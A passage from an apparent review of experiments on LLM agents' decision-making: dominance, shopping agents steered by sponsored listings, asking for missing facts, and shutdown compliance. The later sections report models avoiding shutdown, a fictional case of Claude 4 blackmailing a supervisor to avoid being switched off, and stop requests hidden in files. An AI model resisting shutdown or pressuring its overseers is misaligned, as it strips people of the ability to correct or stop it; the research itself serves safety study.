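The models' choices and prices mostly disagreed in one direction, which suggests that the first figure isn't pure noise, even though a model that chose by tossing a coin would also disagree with its own prices half the time. At the lowest settings, models chose the likelier prize but put a higher price on the larger one in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in 9.5%. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s.

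The models' choices and prices rarely disagreed on the dominance pairs. This is probably because the models usually identified the better gamble, even though they had no stable way of trading off a prize's size against its likelihood. Choices and prices would also agree if a model both chose the dominated gamble and priced it higher, but that seems unlikely for these models.

Models' choices between gambles may not predict much about what they do in ordinary tasks. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, measured the risk preferences of 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The models' answers to survey questions about risk predicted how risky their advice was on real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to start a new career, but their choices between lotteries and sure payments didn't. This result concerns attitudes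 to risk, so it doesn't directly show that compliance with dominance fails to carry over to ordinary tasks. It is still a reason to test agents on tasks like the ones they will do.

### Better options the agent never looks at

In a real store, an agent has to find the options before it can compare them. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on websites designed to steer them toward worse purchases. In one experiment, the researchers moved a product that was not the best one for the user's request to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. When the product was in its normal place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Its description and price did not change, so the position affected whether agents bought the product after seeing it, as well as whether they saw it.

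The harder tasks placed the best product deep in the search results. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a high reasoning setting, failed 50 of these tasks. In each failure, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought a product that met the user's requirements but wasn't the best available. More reasoning about the products on the first page couldn't have led it to the best one on a later page.

As with task logs, how the agent's choice is judged depends on which alternatives the observer counts. The agent may have complied fully on the page it read and still failed when judged across all 88 pages. Reading more pages also takes time and computing power, so stopping early could be reasonable if the likely improvement is small. *CAVEAT* suggests that agents misjudge when to stop, since they often said they had searched enough whether they succeeded or failed.

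Many shopping experiments don't test dominance. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of real products with similar prices and ratings. The products differed in other ways, so neither was better for every buyer. Price, rating, order and short sales messages affected the models much more than they affected people. A lower price changed people's choices by about 10 percentage points, as did a message such as "This product is a best seller!", while some of the effects on models exceeded 90 points.

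### Models without a single goal

If a model's choices and prices disagree, no single utility function explains both. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that choices alone can also be inconsistent. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in lists of 50 items, including jokes and people whom a runaway car could hit in a moral dilemma. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

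Random errors around one ranking would produce some cycles like this, but Chawla and colleagues found that the cycles they observed were too large for such errors to explain, even when the wording and order of the items were fixed. A mixture of several rankings, with the model using one of them for each answer, often predicted the choices better. On the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

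This is a serious problem for an observer who predicts a model's choices by first learning its goal, but a smaller one for an observer who relies on dominance. If A ranks above B under every goal in the mixture, the model should take A whichever goal it is using. This may be why the models in the May 2026 experiment did well on the dominance pairs even though their answers on the tradeoff pairs were so inconsistent.

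The advantage disappears when the agent makes a series of linked choices. Suppose an agent prices a gamble with a likely prize at 7 dollars and a gamble with a large prize at 9 dollars, but prefers the likely prize when it chooses between the two directly. It starts with the likely-prize gamble and sells it for 7 dollars, then buys the large-prize gamble for 9 dollars and swaps it for the likely-prize gamble. If the agent is willing to trade at its own prices, it accepts every step and ends up with its original gamble and 2 dollars less. Refusing to trade would have dominated the whole series, although no single step offered a choice between a dominated option and a better one.

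People can make a similar mistake with just two decisions. Suppose someone has to choose between a sure gain of 49 dollars and a coin toss to win 100 dollars or nothing. They also have to choose between a sure loss of 50 dollars and a coin toss to lose 100 dollars or nothing. Someone who takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss will finish either 49 dollars up or 51 down. Gambling on the gain and accepting the sure loss would leave them 50 dollars up or 50 down, a dollar better in both cases.

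*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) cites experiments by Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people frequently chose dominated combinations of this kind. The paper also proves, within its model of preferences, that someone who judges decisions in separate groups cannot always avoid dominated combinations, unless the grouping doesn't affect their choices. Judging more of the decisions together makes these combinations easier to avoid.

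Similarly, an AI agent that divides a job among several sessions could avoid dominated options in every session and still produce a dominated result overall. Most of the experiments on models can't detect this because they use one question at a time.

### When a low price looks like a warning

An agent that passes over a cheaper listing may think that the listings differ in some way the experimenter didn't intend. Allouah and colleagues looked at the explanations models gave when they failed to choose the better listing. Some models treated all eight listings as identical and seem not to have noticed the difference. Others identified the better listing but bought another one without giving a reason. Others explained their choice by saying, for example, that the low price might be a display error or a sign of an outdated listing, or that the standard price was safer.

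Only some of these explanations would make the choice unranked. If a low price suggests an outdated listing, the agent is weighing the saving against an extra risk. Suppose the usual price is $50 and the agent thinks a cheaper listing is 2 percentage points more likely to turn out worthless. A 1% discount saves 50 cents, but the extra risk costs about a dollar on average, so paying full price is better. A 10% discount saves $5, so the cheaper listing is better.

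Most models missed large discounts less often than small ones, which fits equally well with this kind of suspicion and with a failure to notice small differences.

The rating tests help separate the two, because a slightly higher rating at the same price is hard to read as a bad sign. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the listing with the 0.1-star advantage 28.7% of the time but the one with the 1% discount only 0.5% of the time, so suspicion of low prices can't explain most of its failures. A more plausible explanation is that the model treated 0.1 stars as too small to matter. An indifferent model would miss the better listing up to 87.5% of the time, depending on how it broke the tie, and GPT-4o's rate of 71.7% isn't far below that. Even so, a higher rating is at least weak evidence of a better product, and the agent could have acted on it without giving anything up.

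Models' explanations are also uncertain evidence, because a model can give a reason that had no effect on its choice. A better test would be to tell the agent that all eight listings are for the same new item from the same seller, and that the prices are correct. If it then buys the cheapest one, its earlier choices probably reflected doubts about quality, but if it still buys the one in the top row, they probably didn't.

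Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues asked one group which of Birnbaum's lotteries they preferred and which was more likely to give a better outcome. Of 395 people, 196 chose the worse lottery both before and after training, and each time also judged it more likely to give the better outcome. These 196 people wanted the better chance of a good prize and were wrong about which lottery offered it; they weren't after something that the description of the prizes left out.

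Counting correct predictions does not distinguish an agent that doubts the cheaper listing's quality from one that makes a mistake, since both pass over the listing that the ordering favors. A guarantee of quality should be enough to make the suspicious agent buy the cheaper listing, but the mistaken agent needs a larger discount or a clearer display.

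## Experiments on whether AI agents take free information and keep themselves running

Menu inclusion seems to predict that agents will accept free information, because they can always ignore it, and will prefer to keep running, because they can usually stop later. But in experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI agents often failed to collect information they needed, and in the largest test they nearly always stopped when told to.

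### Asking before acting

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for facts missing from their instructions. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, while a simulated operator knows several more facts about that day. For example, an agent planning rides for two vehicles may not know that vehicle 1 must return to its depot by 10:00. The operator gives this fact if the agent asks when vehicle 1 is due back, but a general question about other constraints reveals nothing. The agent knows that its first plan counts, and questions don't lower its score.

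The table shows how four models did. A loss of 0 means the best possible plan, and a loss of 1 means a plan that nobody could carry out.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that couldn't work | Loss when it had to ask | Loss when given every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
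| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The missing facts were very valuable, and the models could use them once they had them. Yet on average every model stopped asking before reaching the limit of 15 messages from the operator. Stopping early is consistent with the ordering if the agent is sure that no further answer could change its plan, because asking would then gain it nothing. But most of the plans failed, so any such confidence was usually misplaced.

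Waiting for a correction was a poor substitute for asking. When people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have fixed it. After up to two revisions, the models' average losses were still between 0.42 and 0.62.

The ordering ranks asking above not asking, but it doesn't determine which question to ask. Some goals depend on when vehicle 1 is due back and others on when vehicle 2 is, so the two answers are unranked signals. To choose between them, an agent has to reason about a particular goal. Tang and colleagues also tested this choice by pairing many of the facts that change the best plan with a "twin", a similar-sounding fact that doesn't. In the vehicle example, the twin is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40.

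The three models that asked questions regularly had learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins before they made their first plans. This small preference for useful facts disappeared on a set of 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

### When looking removes an option

Agents also need to notice when information isn't free. For *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) wrote 60 short stories in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Under one rule, reading a record only gives the agent information. Under the other, whatever the agent has read stays true after it travels back, so reading can make it impossible to change the fact it needs to change.

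In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that its members remember to load onto their van only 3 times in 10. The agent can go back and load it. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall. Under the first rule, looking at the photo does no harm. Under the second, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head in the hall, in which case the agent can't load it, so looking first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

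Half of the stories contain a harmful record of this kind. The table shows how often each model read the record, and how often the model succeeded when reading the record locked facts in. The best possible policy would have succeeded 91% of the time.

| Model | Read it when reading only informs | Read it when reading locks facts | Read it when a note said what it locks | Success when reading locks facts, without notes |
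|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% | 45% |

When reading the record gave them information and had no other effect, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly. They often skipped the record, but in most of these stories it contained nothing they could use, so skipping it didn't make them do worse. An experiment could hardly show agents following the ordering more closely.

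When reading a record locked in the facts, the same three models kept reading records they should have left alone. They understood the rule but didn't reliably apply it before reading. After a harmful reading, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted the change that had become impossible, and Sonnet attempted it in about two fifths of cases but nearly always predicted that it would fail. In one story, acting at once would have succeeded with probability 0.6 and reading first with probability 0.3. Haiku worked out what acting at once would achieve and what a bad result from reading would mean, but didn't compare the two choices.

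When every record carried a general reminder that reading could make some changes impossible, without specifying which ones, harmful readings fell to between 1% and 6% for these three models. They could evidently work out which records to avoid. Their information gathering therefore looks at least partly like a habit that they don't always reconsider when the usual reason for it doesn't apply. Zhang also cites research by Lee and colleagues in which models paid for checks that couldn't change their decisions.

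The time travel is artificial, but ordinary observations can also have consequences. Zhang's examples include reading a message when the sender gets a read receipt, and running a laboratory test that uses up the only sample.

### When other people react to what an agent knows

Information can also do harm because of how other people respond to it. Zhang cites a 1971 result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer showing that traders can be worse off if they learn the outcome before they trade.

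Suppose two farmers live in different valleys, and rain will fall in only one valley, with each equally likely. The farmer who gets rain will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other will harvest none. If both dislike risk, they can agree in advance to share the harvest and be sure of 50 sacks each. But if a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the forecast comes out, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, which both like less than a sure 50. Either farmer could ignore the forecast but couldn't make the other ignore it, so neither can still get the sure 50 sacks.

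If only one farmer sees the forecast, its value depends on whether the other farmer knows they have seen it. A farmer who looks in secret can share when their own valley will stay dry, getting 50 sacks, and refuse when it will rain, getting 100. If the other farmer knows, an offer to share reveals that the informed farmer's valley will stay dry, so the other refuses. The informed farmer then gets 100 sacks if it rains in their valley and none if it stays dry.

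The ordering therefore favors looking at free information only when others won't notice and respond. It may not hold for an AI agent that negotiates for a customer if the other side knows which documents the agent has opened.

Agents that share a goal don't have this conflict. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, use the Blackwell order to show that the combined information of several agents is at least as informative as the result of a vote or debate among them. That result depends only on what the agents know, so anyone with all of their information could work it out and would often know more.

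### Stopping when asked

The survival prediction is harder to test because an agent that keeps running may just be finishing its work. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models solved a series of math problems and learned partway through that a shutdown was coming. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time.

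These rates depended heavily on the instructions. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced avoidance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown mattered more than the task, and 2% when it gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found in 2025 that three models stopped avoiding shutdown when they were told how to let it happen. The models also stopped when they learned that the developers were going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If they had wanted to survive for their own sake, that news should have made them resist more. Thorstad describes a more extreme case, a fictional scenario in which Claude 4 blackmailed a supervisor who planned to switch it off.

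In a newer and much larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a stop request into each of a set of recordings of agents doing software work and observed what a model did next. In the main experiment, seven models received 63,000 such requests and could check whether each one came from their operator. They failed to stop about 2% of the time.

Stopping and carrying on are better interpreted as unranked in these tests. A model that has learned to follow instructions may care whether it stopped when asked, which it can't achieve by carrying on. Thorstad adds that people who ask an agent to stop may have noticed a problem, so an agent that wants what they want should expect less good to come from continuing. If stopping only reduced the agent's options, the ordering would favor carrying on in all these tests, and the models' compliance with it would be 2%, compared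 with 50% for a coin toss.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which the models couldn't check where a request came from. The table gives the rates for Terminal-Bench 2, one of the three sets of tasks. The last column comes from a separate test that hid stop requests in files or query results. The right response was to ignore these requests.

| Model | Didn't stop, could check the source | Didn't stop, couldn't check | Stopped for a hidden request |
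|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The models that most readily obeyed genuine requests they couldn't verify also tended to be the easiest to stop with a hidden request. A high refusal rate in the middle column may therefore reflect caution about instructions from unverified sources more than self-preservation.

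### Why some agents keep going

In all three sets of tasks, models that could check the source were least likely to carry on when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. In recordings of real developers' sessions, they carried on 0.3% of the time after a cancellation and 2.7% of the time after a plain request to stop. If the models resisted stopping because running is useful for almost any goal, it shouldn't matter much whether their current task still needs doing.

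Models that didn't stop also cited the task in their explanations. Between 12% and 26% of their responses gave the task priority, depending on the set of tasks, and another 5% to 14% said the work was nearly finished. When one order to stop mentioned that the budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi K3 treated it as a reason to finish quickly.

An agent that keeps running to finish its task is still reasoning about means and ends, because it can't finish the task after a shutdown. But it reasons from a goal that somebody gave it. An observer who knows the task can predict that the agent will keep running, but can't infer from this behavior that an agent with another goal would do the same.

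Learned habits probably explain much of the rest. On Terminal-Bench 2, when models didn't stop, they called the request suspicious in 39% of responses, although few of those models used the available check. Developers train models to distrust instructions that turn up in unexpected places, which can lead them to mistake a genuine request for an attack. When no check was available, most of the models that didn't stop carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay. Stories about machines that resist their makers may also have influenced the models, but none of these experiments varied what the models had read, so they can't show how much.

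The task and mistrust together seem to explain these results better than reasoning that would apply to any goal. That conclusion covers only goals that people gave the models in their instructions. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent with a misaligned goal from training might resist more, and that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. The tests also didn't offer the models money, computing power or access beyond what their tasks required, so they don't measure how often models acquire resources they don't need.

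### Training agents not to pay for a longer run

Developers could also try to train agents for which running longer isn't an advantage. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that makes paperclips and can either allow a shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

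| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip whether shutdown is early or late, so this agent allows it.

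Thornley's general rule, Neutrality, applies when two options allow the same run lengths. The agent takes option A over option B if A is at least as good for every length and better for at least one. This resembles comparing two health plans at every level of medical bills, except that the agent's choice also changes how likely each length is, and the rule doesn't account for that.

Ignoring how a choice changes the likelihood of each situation is usually a mistake. Thorstad compares it to deciding not to pay your taxes because you would be better off whether or not you go to jail, which overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers this kind of objection by saying that such reasoning fails for people who prefer one situation to the other, as nearly everyone prefers freedom to jail. The proposed agent has no preference between a short run and a long one. It therefore falls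 outside the class of expected utility maximizers that menu inclusion assumes, so the survival argument doesn't apply to it.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They put an agent in the same situation 32 times and reduced its reward whenever it repeated a run length. The agent gets the most reward by varying the length at random and doing as well as it can within the length it picks.

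The language models tested were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small by 2026 standards. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with an average probability of 99.5% and Llama with 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50%, and the models still nearly always chose the better option among those of the same length.

The more demanding test offered the models a way to delay shutdown that they hadn't seen in training. As in the paperclip example, delaying raised the average score but lowered the score for every length of run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training cut Qwen's average probability of choosing the delay from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, delaying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterward, it was the most likely choice on less than 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.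 A trained model that always took its most likely choice would almost never delay shutdown in this test, but one that chose at random according to its probabilities would still do so about a quarter of the time.

The rule settles only some choices about shutdown. If resisting doesn't change how well off the agent is at any length of run, neither option ranks higher, and the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent in such cases. If resisting leaves the agent better off at every length, resisting ranks higher. Qwen mostly followed the rule here, while Llama still tended not to delay shutdown, which may be safer but isn't what the rule requires. If resisting helps at some lengths and hurts at others, neither option ranks higher. For such cases, Thornley proposes a stronger version of the rule, in which the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, but its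 choice then depends on its goal.

The rule also removes a reason for the agent to keep running, even when everyone would want it to. Thorstad describes a maze in which an agent can press a button to gain three more moves and reach a second coin. An agent trained to be neutral presses the button only about half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. Cullen and colleagues found that their maze agents collected 11% to 18% more of the available coins in new mazes than conventionally trained agents. But this measure counts only the coins available within the run length the agent chose, so it leaves out the coins an agent misses by choosing a shorter run.
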